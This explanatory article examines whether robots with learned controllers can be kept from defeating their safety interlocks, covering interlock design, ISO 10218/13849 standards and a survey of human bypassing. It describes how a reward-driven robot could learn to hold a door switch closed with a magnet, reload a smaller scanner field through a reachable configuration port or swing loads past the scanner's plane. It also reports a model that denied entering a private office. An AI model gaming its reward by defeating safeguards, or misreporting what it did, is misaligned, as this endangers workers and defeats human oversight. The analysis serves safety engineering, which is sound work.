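# Can Learning Robots Be Kept from Defeating Their Own Safety Interlocks?

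## Interlocks, learned controllers and the ways one can defeat the other

A safety interlock is a device or circuit that prevents hazardous machine motion unless a stated condition holds. A microwave oven, for example, heats only while its door is shut. Factories fit interlocks to presses, lathes, packaging lines and robots, where the condition is usually that a guard door is closed or that nobody stands in a marked area. The engineers who developed these devices expected the machine to repeat a program somebody wrote, and they expected any attempt to bypass the interlock to come from a person, typically an operator who tapes down a switch to keep the line running. A growing number of robots now have learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from training on data or reward rather than explicit rules. Such a controller could learn to bypass its own interlock. Whether engineers can prevent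 that depends on details of the robot's wiring and training.

### An example cell

Suppose a robot arm lifts metal parts out of a bin and sets them in a fixture. The fence around it has a door for people who come in to clear jams, and a switch on the door frame senses whether the door is shut. An emergency-stop button hangs next to the door. On another side, the fence has an opening through which workers push trolleys of parts. This opening has no door, so a laser scanner beside it sweeps an infrared beam horizontally about 20 centimetres above the floor. The scanner switches its output off when anything enters the protective field, an area the installer has drawn on the scanner's map.

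Two computers run the cell. The task controller controls where the arm goes, and any learning takes place there. The safety controller reads the door switch, the scanner and the button, and determines whether the arm's motors can have power. Stopping the arm when the door opens is a safety function, meaning one whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. The safety controller is therefore safety-rated, which means it is designed and assessed to fail dangerously no more often than a stated rate. Standards express this rate as a performance level from a to e. The safety controller's program is short, and engineers lock it with a password once the cell goes into service.

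### What happens when the door opens

While the door is shut, the safety controller puts 24 volts on two separate wires to the door switch. A magnet on the door holds two contacts inside the switch closed, so current flows through both and returns to two inputs on the safety controller. As long as those inputs and the ones from the scanner and the button are live, the safety controller feeds current to the coils of two contactors, which are heavy relays wired one after the other in the supply to the motors. Electricity also holds off the arm's brakes, which springs would otherwise clamp shut.

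When someone opens the door, the magnet moves away, both contacts open and both inputs fall to zero. The safety controller then cuts the current to the contactor coils, in some cells at once and in others after giving the drives a moment to brake the arm under control. The contactors open, the motors lose power, the springs clamp the brakes and the arm stands still. This is a protective stop, which a safeguard triggers automatically. An emergency stop works in much the same way, but a person has to press the button. The cell's safe state, the condition into which a safeguard puts the machine, is standstill with the power removed. The task controller receives a message that the arm has stopped, but nothing it sends back can hold the contactors closed. Closing the door does not restart the arm. A person outside the fence must first check that the cell is empty and press a reset button.

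If a forklift cuts the door cable, current stops reaching the inputs, just as it does when the door opens, and the arm stops. Designers deliberately let the arm move only while current flows, so that a severed wire, a loose plug or a dead power supply stops it. If opening the door sent a stop signal instead, the cell would work equally well until the cable broke. After that, opening the door would have no effect on the arm.

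Some faults can still produce the signal that allows the arm to run. If a crushed cable presses a live wire against one of the return wires, that input stays live even when the door is open. The second channel protects against this, because the safety controller stops the arm and blocks a reset when the two inputs differ. The controller also interrupts the voltage on each wire for a tiny fraction of a second, at different times, and checks that each interruption appears on the right input. If the contacts of one contactor weld together, the other contactor still breaks the circuit.

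These measures protect against parts that wear out or break, but they do little against a spare magnet held next to the door switch. Both contacts would stay closed, both inputs would match, every test pulse would return on time, and the arm would keep running with the door open.

### Controllers that learn

Reinforcement learning is training by trial. At each step the controller receives an observation, such as joint angles and a camera image, and puts out an action, such as a motion command. It then receives a number, the reward, according to a rule that its developers chose: say, one point for each part in the fixture. The mapping from what the controller observes to what it does is its policy, today nearly always a neural network. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, the sum of rewards over a run, in which later rewards usually count for slightly less:

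G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ a little below 1.

In the simplest algorithms, the policy acts with some randomness. After each run, the algorithm adjusts the network to make the actions taken more likely if the return was above average and less likely if it was below, regardless of why the return was high or low. It repeats this a very large number of times, mostly in simulation.

Many robots learn from demonstrations instead. A roboticist explained in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that somebody steers the robot remotely through the task hundreds of times, and developers train a model on the recordings. This training often produces a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into arm movements.

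General-purpose models, the kind behind chat assistants, have also begun to control robots. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which such models set motor torques directly, wrote controller code, trained a new policy by reinforcement learning, or gave high-level orders to an already trained policy. Direct control of the joints mostly failed. Speed is one obstacle, because keeping a legged robot upright in real time would take about 83 commands a second and the models managed fewer than one. The testers therefore paused the simulator while each model worked out its next command. The models did much better when they gave orders to a trained policy. When they trained their own locomotion policies, they also controlled the reward function, so a language model may set the rule for what counts as success in a robot's training.

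Having the slow model write the software beforehand avoids the speed problem. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), a coding agent wrote a program, ran it on a real robot, inspected the failures and revised the code. A person reset the scene for trials in at most ten rounds per task. The developers then froze each program and ran it without the agent or a person in the loop. The programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials across eight tasks, some of which needed two arms.

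Learned control has reached working factories. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 has sorted parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of loose bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, while one model tracked the workflow and a second moved the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%. This was a proof of concept, and Google did not disclose the number of trials, so the figure supports the claim that such systems work on a live line but offers little evidence of how they behave over a year.

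General-purpose models perform less evenly across tasks. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model practised a task five times with a simulated humanoid, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested on ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes over ten tasks. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, but in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack.

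The clearest example of the pace of change is Project Fetch, in which the AI company Anthropic had staff without robotics experience program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. In August 2025, a team with help from the company's model Claude took 181 minutes to complete four of the programming tasks, and a team without it took 361. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that less than a year later, a newer Claude model did the same four in under ten minutes. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task. The model still could not bring back the ball. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) also describes a near-accident in the earlier trial. The team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser caught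 the robot and switched it off by hand, whereas in the cell a scanner would have stopped it.

### Three kinds of defeat, and dependence

Defeating an interlock means making it ineffective. A learned controller could do this by altering the interlock, causing its sensor to give a false reading, or reaching the hazard without triggering the interlock.

Altering an interlock can mean changing its hardware or its settings. In the example cell, the arm might knock the scanner's bracket so that the scanner covers the fence instead of the trolley opening. Changing the settings requires no physical contact. Suppose a general-purpose model maintains the task software and has been asked to reduce downtime, and the safety controller's configuration port is on the same network, with its password in a shared folder. The model could load a smaller protective field, and the arm would stop less often.

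A robot can defeat an interlock without damaging it by causing the sensor to give a false reading. If the arm handles part holders with magnets in them, it might put one down against the door frame, beside the switch. The switch would then register a closed door even when the door is open. People on factory floors also use magnets to defeat interlocks this way.

In the remaining case, the interlock works but is never triggered. The installer sized the protective field for the reach of the bare arm. If the arm is carrying a long steel bar, a policy trained for speed may learn to swing the bar out through the trolley opening to save half a second per part. The bar passes at chest height, far above the scanner's scanning plane, and can hit a worker who is standing just outside the field and has not triggered the interlock.

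A policy can also depend on its safeguard without defeating it, which means it behaves safely only while the safeguard is present and correcting it. For example, the arm might train in the cell for months, with the scanner stopping it each time a worker came near the opening. The policy would have a spotless safety record because it never experienced a collision, but it would never have had to slow down for a person by itself. If the company then copied the policy to a second cell, where the scanner covers a smaller area, the arm would move at full speed beside people.

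*ACE-CaP-0* reports a case in which a controller seems to have depended on the conditions of its development. An agent refined a program for plugging in a charger entirely in simulation, and the finished program then failed every trial on the real robot at the first step, grasping the plug. The simulated depth camera lacked the real one's blind regions at close range, and the developers think the program had come to rely on measurements that the real camera could not supply. They made only one such development run, so the failure rate itself means little. But a safeguard that is always on during training is also a condition of development, and a policy can come to rely on it in the same way.

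### Why none of this takes intent

A robot can learn to defeat its interlock without intending to. Suppose an arm places a part every ten seconds, or 360 an hour, and earns a point for each. Workers open the door five times an hour, and each time the interlock stops the arm for two minutes, which prevents it from placing twelve parts, so an ordinary hour earns 300 points. In one run the arm happens to set a magnetic holder down beside the door switch. The magnet keeps the switch from detecting the open door, so the stops cease and the hour earns 360 points. The learning algorithm then makes the actions of that run more likely, and after enough repetitions the arm routinely puts the holder there, even though its network may contain nothing that corresponds to a door, a switch or a worker.

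This scenario assumes that the arm discovers the trick by chance during training and that stops lower its score. If the arm trains in a simulator with no door, or if the developers leave stopped time out of the score, training rewards the trick less or not at all.

Controllers that learn in other ways can also come to defeat an interlock. A network trained on demonstrations copies what people did, including their habit of parking holders beside the switch. A coding agent that revises a program until the task is finished will tend to keep a revision that avoids stops, regardless of why it avoids them.

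A robot can also defeat an interlock simply by misperceiving its surroundings, with no reward involved. In an office test by Berman and colleagues, a robot dog controlled by a Claude model approached a small trash can. The model recognised the can and judged it to be out of the way, but the robot walked into it, caught a leg and dragged it for a couple of metres. Had the can been a scanner on a floor bracket, the robot would have altered a safety device. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in controlled tests of five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always chose well when they only had to describe in text what they would do. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misread the scene, and one small model brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers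 designed the situations to provoke failures, so the 30% figure doesn't estimate how often this would happen in homes. The results do mean that a model's good choices in text are weak evidence of how it will act when controlling a robot.

### What a yes would require

A way of keeping learning robots from defeating their safety interlocks is useful only if the robots can still do their jobs, since permanently cutting their power would also prevent it. "Kept from" can also mean three different things, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

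The claim that a robot cannot defeat its interlock is about the machine and its surroundings. For example, the arm may be too short to reach the door switch, and there may be no cable or radio link between the task controller and the safety controller's settings. If the claim is true, it holds for any policy, including future ones. But the argument for it covers only the routes that somebody thought of. An engineer who measured the arm's reach may have forgotten that the robot could use a bar to reach the switch.

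The claim that a policy does not defeat its interlock covers only that policy under the conditions in which it was observed, and must be established again if the developers retrain the policy or the company rearranges the cell. Establishing it also takes a long time. After 1,000 hours without a defeat, and assuming a constant rate, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about three per 1,000 hours. A safety function at performance level d, a common requirement for robots, must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. Showing by observation alone that a policy defeats its interlock that rarely would take three million hours without a defeat, or more than 340 years of continuous running.

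The phrase "would be noticed" allows that a defeat may happen, so safety depends on someone finding a trace of it before anyone gets hurt. If a technician checks the door switch every morning, a misplaced magnet can leave people unprotected for up to a day. The trace also has to be independent of what the controller reports. In the tests by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, one of the strongest models denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. If the controller is a program like those in *ACE-CaP-0*, an engineer can read it and look for the line that moves a holder to the door frame, but the parameters of a large network contain no such line.

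The claims are also easier to support for some routes than for others. Removing a network cable gives strong support for "cannot" in the case of remote changes to settings. For the swinging bar, both "cannot" and "would be noticed" are hard to support, because the arm needs its freedom of movement to work and the interlock has nothing to record. None of the three claims covers dependence, since a policy that depends on the safeguard may never defeat it. To detect dependence, someone has to switch the safeguard off, in simulation or in an empty cell, and watch what the arm does.

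## What robot safety standards require and what they assume

An integrator is a company that combines a robot arm with a gripper, safeguards and controls to make a working cell. Before the example cell goes into service, its integrator has to decide how reliable the door interlock must be, how far the scanner's protective field must reach, and which other hazards need a safeguard. Three standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) guide those decisions. ISO 12100 covers how to assess risk, ISO 13849-1 covers how to make a safety function reliable enough, and ISO 10218 sets requirements specific to industrial robots and their cells. Many of the standards' requirements protect people whatever software moves the arm, but others do so only while the arm keeps moving as it did when the integrator tested it.

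### How the three standards fit together

ISO 12100 applies to all kinds of machinery. As Lundteigen explains in *Machine Safety* (2026), the builder first defines the machine's limits: what it is for, how far it can move, who will be near it and how people could foreseeably misuse it. The builder then lists the hazards, estimates the risk from each and reduces any risk that is too high. To do this, the builder first tries to remove the hazard through design, for example by fitting a weaker motor. If that is impossible, the builder adds a safeguard such as an interlocked door. Warnings, training and protective clothing deal only with the remaining risk. The arm in the example cell has to lift heavy parts, so the integrator cannot make it harmless and needs the door.

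ISO 13849-1 sets out how to determine how reliable a safeguard must be when it relies on a control system. The integrator considers whether an injury could be permanent, how often people enter the danger zone and whether they could get out of the way. A blow from the arm could kill, and workers open the door five times an hour. *IFA Report 2/2017e*, a guide from the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), counts anything more than once every 15 minutes as frequent. The safeguard therefore needs performance level (PL) e, the highest, if the arm is too fast to dodge, or PL d if a worker could step aside.

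ISO 10218 sets a default of PL d for a robot's protective stop. A standard for one type of machine takes precedence over the general standards for machines that comply with it, as ISO (2026) confirms in a draft revision of ISO 13849-2. The integrator can therefore adopt PL d without going through the three questions.

Part 1 of ISO 10218 is for manufacturers of robot arms, and Part 2 is for integrators. Roberta Nelson Shea, who led the working group that revised the standard, explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that the "robot application" in Part 2 consists of the gripper, the intended use, the task program and the parts that the robot handles. A robot cell is an application together with its safeguards. The integrator therefore assesses the task program as part of the application, which is difficult if a training algorithm keeps changing it.

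### What changed in 2025

ISO published new editions of both parts in February 2025 to replace those of 2011. The old edition required PL d for all safety functions, along with a structure that tolerates a single fault. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an annex to the new Part 2 lists almost every conceivable safety function and gives each a default level. The default is PL c for an emergency stop and PL d for both a protective stop and reduced speed, which limits the robot to 250 millimetres per second. An integrator who wants a different level has to justify it with a more thorough risk assessment.

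Every robot application must have the reduced-speed function, but the robot does not have to run that slowly all the time. Technicians typically use the function when they work inside the fence, for instance to set where the arm picks up a part.

The lower default for the emergency stop reflects its role as a backup. DGUV points out that people need it most when the other safeguards have failed or somebody has defeated them. If the arm has left a magnetic holder beside the door switch and a worker walks in, the remaining protection is an emergency stop button with a lower default level than the interlock, and someone has to notice the danger and reach the button in time.

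The 2025 edition also explicitly states requirements that readers previously had to infer. According to Nelson Shea, Part 1 used to require only a few safety functions and now requires more than 20. This helps with learned controllers because a safety-rated limit on speed or joint range acts on the arm itself, so it works equally well whether the commands come from a written program or a neural network.

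Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. Class I covers robots too weak to pose a significant hazard, and their safety functions usually need only PL b. Class II covers the rest. Manufacturers use a force test to show that an arm belongs in Class I, so the classification does not depend on how the controller behaves. The class can still change with what the arm is holding, because even a weak arm can cause a serious injury with a knife.

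The new edition takes over the rules for robots that share space with people, which ISO had published separately as ISO/TS 15066. IBF Solutions lists three ways of sharing space:

- In hand-guided control, a person leads the arm by hand.
- In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how far away people are, and the robot slows or stops before anyone can reach it.
- In power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but only within limits on force and pressure.

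*ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard* (Wiley Industry News, 2025) reports that the standard also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". An arm that is safe to work beside while it moves foam blocks may be dangerous when it moves sheet metal, so a safety label on the arm alone would mislead people.

Finally, the standard now includes cybersecurity requirements, but only for matters that affect the robot's safety. It also covers the selector that switches a robot between automatic and manual operation. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, people should be able to lock the selector in each position, for example with a key, but a manufacturer may use access codes instead. This choice matters more when a general-purpose model maintains the robot's software, because the model can enter a code that it finds in a configuration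 file but cannot turn a key.

### Legal standing in the EU and the United States

EU law gives manufacturers a reason to follow ISO standards, even though the standards are not laws. On 7 September 2026, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts of ISO 10218:2025 to the official list of harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive. Authorities presume that a robot that complies with a listed standard meets the legal safety requirements that the standard covers.

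The same decision repeals the list from 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces the directive. IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation*, updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission expects to list nearly all the current standards again before the end of 2026. It may restrict the presumption where a standard does not cover a new requirement, such as protecting safety-related software and data against corruption. The Commission has also requested new standards for machines with self-evolving behaviour, the legal term for behaviour that machine learning produces. These and other priority standards were due in January 2026, but the standards bodies did not finish all of them on time.

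In the United States, the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), an industry group, published both parts in September 2025 as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. Such standards are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract makes them binding. A3 also wrote a third part for companies that operate robot cells, because ISO's standards do not address those companies, as Robotics 24/7 notes in *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard*. This gap matters more with learned controllers, because a company may retrain a policy years after the integrator has left.

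### The failure rates behind the letters

ISO 13849-1 defines each performance level as a range of rates of dangerous failure per hour. The right-hand column below converts these rates into the average time between dangerous failures for a cell that runs continuously.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 to 11 years |
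| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

A dangerous failure is one that would stop the safety function from working if someone needed it, though it harms nobody until a person opens the door. If 1,000 cells run continuously and each interlock fails dangerously at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, in the middle of the PL d range, the fleet will have about four such failures a year.

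The rate applies to the whole safety function, from the door switch to the contactors that cut the motors' power, so the integrator has to add up the contributions of all the parts. Contactors wear out with use. In one of Lundteigen's examples, 10% of contactors have failed dangerously after 2 million operations. The failure rate λ is then roughly

λ = 0.1 × (operations per hour) ÷ 2,000,000.

At five door openings an hour, λ is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

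The example cell has two contactors, and either one can cut the power. If they fail independently, each at a rate of λ per hour, and a technician checks them every T hours, the pair fails at a rate of about λ²T. With one check a year, T is 8,760 and the rate is 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, about 1/450 of the rate for a single contactor.

In practice the improvement is smaller, because an overheated cabinet or a voltage surge can damage both contactors at once. Engineers call the share of failures with a common cause β, and the formula becomes

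(1 − β)²λ²T + βλ.

If β is 2%, the result is 5.5 × 10⁻⁹. This is only about 45 times better than a single contactor, and common causes account for nine tenths of the remaining failures.

Diagnostic coverage is the proportion of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect. The safety controller runs one such test by sending brief interruptions down the door switch's wires. If a test reveals a fault, the controller stops the arm. ISO 13849-1 classes coverage below 60% as none, from 60% to under 90% as low, from 90% to under 99% as medium, and 99% or more as high. Under the standard's simplified method, two channels made of long-lived parts reach PL d with low coverage but need high coverage for PL e.

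All of these figures depend on how often the machine stops. Lundteigen calculates that the contactor on a circular saw with an interlocked door has a mean time to dangerous failure of nearly 55,000 years if someone opens the door once a day, but only 57 years if someone opens it every minute for 16 hours a day. A learned controller could cause a similar change. Suppose the policy in the example cell learns to approach the trolley opening at full speed and let the scanner stop it, because this reduces its reward very little. The contactors will then operate far more often than the integrator calculated and wear out sooner.

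### Random faults and a process that searches

These calculations treat failures as random events with a constant rate. A draft ISO technical report on the underlying mathematics says users should check that this assumption fits their system. With a constant rate, the chance of a failure in the next hour, such as a contactor welding shut, does not depend on what happened earlier or on whether the failure would help the robot do its job.

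Learning can make a defeat depend on both. Suppose the arm trains in one-hour runs, and in one run out of 1,000 it accidentally leaves a magnetic holder beside the door switch. That rate of 10⁻³ per hour is already 1,000 times the upper limit for PL d. Without learning, the rate would stay the same. But runs with the holder in place score higher, so training makes the action more common until it occurs in nearly every run.

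Redundancy offers little protection here because the magnet holds both contacts in the switch closed, making β effectively 100% and the second channel useless. A second sensor of a different kind would help more, and DGUV's testing institute considers such diversity a major benefit in general. Suppose the door also has a mechanical switch, which the arm accidentally jams in one run out of 1,000. If this happens independently of the magnet accident, the two coincide in one run out of a million. Either one alone earns no reward because the arm still stops. A million one-hour runs would take 114 years in a real cell. A simulator with 10,000 virtual arms could complete them in 100 rounds, but an arm could find the trick there only if the simulator modeled the magnet and both switches.

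Learned behaviour, unlike wear, also spreads between robots. If a company copies a policy to 200 cells, all 200 arms may acquire the same workaround on the same day, whereas a welded contactor in one cell has no effect on the next.

ISO 13849-1 covers not only random failures but also systematic ones, which engineers can eliminate only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the way people operate the machine or the documentation. DGUV warns that even the best failure rates are worthless if designers overlook something fundamental. Using a door switch that the robot can hold closed with a magnet would be such an oversight.

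The standard assigns no rate to systematic failures and instead gives a list of good practices for dealing with them. The causes in DGUV's overview include wrong dimensions, faulty wiring, power cuts, wear and poor maintenance, but not a controller that scores better when the safety function fails. An integrator who works through the list carefully could therefore still miss the magnet, and the calculated performance level would be the same whether or not they caught it.

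### The separation distance in a shared workspace

The calculation for a shared workspace shows more directly how a change in the robot's motions can undermine a safeguard. Suppose the integrator removes the fence and uses speed and separation monitoring. Sensors measure the distance between the robot and the nearest person, and the safety controller triggers a protective stop when it falls below a minimum S. The robot must come to rest before the person can reach it, even if both are heading straight for each other. In the method from ISO/TS 15066, now part of ISO 10218-2, the distance has four components:

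S = vₚ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + B + Z

Here vₚ is the person's speed and vᵣ the robot's. Tᵣ is the reaction time, from the moment the person comes too close until the robot begins to brake, and Tₛ is the time the robot then needs to stop. B is the distance the robot travels while braking. Z combines several allowances, including ones for sensor measurement errors and for an arm that reaches forward before the sensors detect it.

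For example, a person might walk at 1.6 metres per second while a robot moves at 1.0 metres per second. The reaction time is 0.1 seconds, the stopping time is 0.3 seconds and the allowances total 0.30 metres.

- The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres before the robot is at rest.
- The robot covers 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres before it begins to brake.
- If it slows down evenly, its average speed while braking is 0.5 metres per second, so it covers another 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 metres.

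With the allowances, the minimum distance is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 1.19 metres.

If the controller learns to carry parts with the arm stretched out, because that shortens the path to the fixture, the arm becomes harder to brake and takes 0.5 seconds to stop instead of 0.3. The person then covers 0.96 metres and the braking robot 0.25, so the minimum distance rises to 0.96 + 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.30 = 1.61 metres.

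If the safety controller still uses 1.19 metres, it triggers the stop 0.42 metres too late. In the worst case, where measurement errors and an outstretched hand use up the whole allowance, the person and the robot make contact about 0.37 seconds after the controller triggers the stop, with the robot still moving at nearly half a metre per second. Every component has worked correctly, and the safety function can still have its full performance level.

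### Which limits would catch the longer stop

A safety-rated speed limit of 1.0 metre per second would not detect the problem, because the arm takes longer to stop but moves at the same speed as before, within the limit.

Switching to reduced speed would solve the problem. An arm that takes 0.5 seconds to stop from 1.0 metre per second slows by 2 metres per second every second. At the same braking rate, it can stop from 0.25 metres per second in 0.125 seconds. The minimum distance is then about 0.70 metres, well below the 1.19 metres that the system enforces. But the arm would work at a quarter of its former speed, and few companies would accept this permanently.

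Some robot arms offer a safety-rated limit on stopping time. The safety controller continually calculates how long a stop would take from the arm's current speed, posture and load, and intervenes if the result exceeds the limit. With a limit of 0.3 seconds, the arm could still stretch out, but it would have to move more slowly. This addresses the problem directly and works for any policy, but the safety controller typically relies on a load value that somebody has entered. If the policy learns to pick up two parts at once, the calculation will be wrong unless the arm can measure the extra weight.

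The safety controller can also measure real stops. In DGUV's example of a paper-cutting guillotine, worn parts can lengthen the time the blade takes to stop, so the machine must detect the overrun and shut down. The same check on a robot arm would detect longer stops, whatever caused them. But it would detect a longer stop only after it had happened, and the first might happen with a person nearby. Regular test stops in an empty cell would reduce this risk if they included the outstretched posture.

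The integrator could also base the separation distance on the arm's longest possible stopping time, so that the distance does not depend on which motions the controller chooses. If the arm can always stop within 0.5 seconds at any speed, load and posture that its safety-rated limits allow, 1.61 metres is enough for every policy. However, the robot will stop more often for people who were never in danger, which lowers output and increases the reward available in training for defeating the sensors.

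### Assumptions that hold for any controller, and assumptions that need a fixed program

The protection these standards provide depends on four main assumptions: the task controller cannot write to the safety controller, the integrator has validated how the robot stops, the robot's motions are known, and any misuse comes from people and is foreseeable.

If the task controller cannot write to the safety controller, nothing it learns will change that. Lundteigen explains that builders who combine ordinary and safety functions in one control system must show that the ordinary functions cannot block or delay the safety functions, even when something is faulty. DGUV describes the strictest form of separation, in which engineers write the two programs with different tools and run them on different computers. Many companies prefer to use one tool for both to save money. Ordinary software must then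 never overwrite a safety-related value, and engineers must never join an ordinary value to a safety-related one with a logical OR, because a rule such as "run if the door is shut or the task controller requests it" would let the task controller override the door interlock.

Modern programming tools automatically check for such errors in the ordinary program. These checks give less protection if a coding agent has permission to edit the safety program in the same tool, because the tool could accept the agent's changes as legitimate. The separation therefore has to cover access to the tool and its passwords as well as the connection between the two computers.

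Validated stopping performance holds for any controller only if the tests covered the worst case. If integrators measure the stopping time at the highest speed, heaviest load and longest reach that the safety-rated limits allow, no policy can exceed it as long as the brakes stay in good condition and the load stays within the tested range. A result measured only on the motions in the original program applies only to that program.

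The assumption that the robot's motions are known depends most heavily on a fixed program. An integrator can watch a conventional robot's whole cycle and note every point where it comes near a person. With a learning robot, those observations may no longer apply after retraining. If the robot has safety-rated limits, the integrator can instead assess everything the limits permit, rather than one particular path. This works for speed, the range of each joint and the force the arm exerts, because the robot can measure these itself.

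Separation monitoring works less well when the arm is carrying something. If a bar sticks out half a metre beyond the gripper and the safety system measures only from the gripper, a separation of 1.19 metres is really 0.69. Power and force limiting has a similar weakness. If the arm presses a rounded part against someone with a maximum allowed force of 100 newtons over one square centimetre, the pressure is 100 newtons per square centimetre. If the policy turns the part so that an edge of a tenth of a square centimetre comes first, the pressure is ten times higher, though the force is still within the limit. IBF Solutions notes that pressure limits matter most for sharp-edged parts and tools. An integrator can check these limits for each grip in a fixed program, but a learned controller may use a grip that nobody tested. The limits also don't stop the arm from setting a magnet down in the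 wrong place, since it can do that slowly and gently.

The last assumption is that misuse comes from people. Part 2 covers misuse that is "reasonably foreseeable by the integrator" (ISO, 2025), which in practice means misuse by people. ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks on guards, likewise has designers consider why a person might want to defeat one. A fixed program has no such motive, so it used to be reasonable to leave the robot itself out of this analysis. With a learned controller, the integrator also needs to know what the training rewarded and whether stops lowered the score, but that information usually belongs to the company that trained the policy. ISO 12100 allows the integrator to list "the robot holds the door switch closed" as a hazard. However, integrators have decades of experience with workers taping down switches and no comparable experience with learned controllers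 to help them foresee such hazards.

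## Surveys of how often people defeat machine interlocks

Most evidence on how well interlocks resist people with a reason to defeat them comes from factory workers. The best-known figure comes from a 2006 study by HVBG, the association of accident insurers that later became DGUV. DGUV still calls it the only systematic study of the subject. By averaging expert opinions, the study estimated that 37% of safeguards were permanently or temporarily defeated. The figure is better known as a share of machines, in the claim that people have defeated the safeguards on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines in Germany.

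### How the German study arrived at 37%

*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) used two questionnaires, one for general estimates and one for individual cases, because accident statistics did not record whether anyone had defeated a safeguard. Inspecting every machine was not practical either, because the metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000 companies. According to DGUV, a full count would probably have paralysed the insurers' services for years.

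In 2004, 940 people completed the general questionnaire, many of them at the insurers' training centres. About 65% were inspectors or workplace safety specialists. DGUV reports that, on average, respondents estimated that 14.1% of safeguards on machines were permanently defeated and 22.7% temporarily, a total of just under 37%.

In its press release, DGUV turned this into "at least 37%" of machines. The difference matters because many machines have several safeguards. If a machine has three, and each independently has a 37% chance of being defeated, the chance that at least one is defeated is 75%. If people tend to defeat all the safeguards on the same few machines, the share of machines with a defeated safeguard is much closer to 37%. The questionnaire also gives no basis for "at least", since experts can guess too high as well as too low.

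These figures are respondents' estimates, not inspection results. Individual answers varied widely. For permanent defeats, the standard deviation was 14.5 percentage points, slightly more than the average. Because there were so many respondents, the standard error was only about half a point, but that reflects the precision of the average estimate, not its accuracy. Inspectors' estimates added up to 38% and those of companies' own safety specialists to 32%. The specialists know their plants better but also have more reason to view them favorably.

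The second questionnaire recorded 202 actual cases. Inspectors used it when they found a defeated safeguard or when staff pointed one out, so the results show what people did but not how common defeats are. Inspectors completed only about 31% of the forms on site, which may make the details less reliable. Electromechanical position switches were the most frequent target, with 117 of 279 mentions. People typically pushed a spare actuator into the switch, bridged its contacts or removed it. This took 12 minutes on average, and in about three quarters of cases nobody had to make or buy a tool or key.

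Only five of the 202 machines were robots or robot systems. None of the forms mentioned a laser scanner like the one in the example cell, but perhaps few of these workshops had one. DGUV warns that inspectors may have noticed visible defeats more easily than changes to software, which are the kind a controller could make if it can reach a configuration port.

### Why people defeat safeguards

In the general questionnaire, 43% of the explanations concerned time: working faster, coping with time pressure or raising output. Convenience and poorly designed safeguards were also common. In the recorded cases, operators mentioned speed too, but many wanted a better view of the tool or the workpiece.

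Some people had little choice but to defeat a safeguard. Of the machines on which people had defeated one for set-up or automatic running, about 30 to 40% offered no safe way to do the job. DGUV notes that some maintenance was impossible without bypassing a safeguard. In 69% of cases, people who had defeated a safeguard for a particular task did not restore it for automatic running.

In the same study, only 68 people estimated how much longer it would take to clear a fault without defeating the safeguard. Their average estimate was 59% longer, according to DGUV, but estimates ranged from no difference to 600%, so a few very high ones pull the average up.

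Fear of injury did little to discourage these operators. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the danger from the defeated safeguard at 2.5 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.2. More than 80% of the operators did not feel unsafe. More fearful operators may have left their safeguards alone, in which case they would not appear among the 202 cases.

DGUV explains this with reinforcement, the principle that people repeat behaviour that has good consequences. Defeating a safeguard always saves time and rarely leads to an accident, so operators do it more often and come to consider it harmless. The company also tolerated defeats in nearly 60% of the cases and expected operators to carry them out in 14%. In 19 cases the manufacturer's own service staff had shown people how to defeat the safeguard.

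### Later figures from Germany and Switzerland

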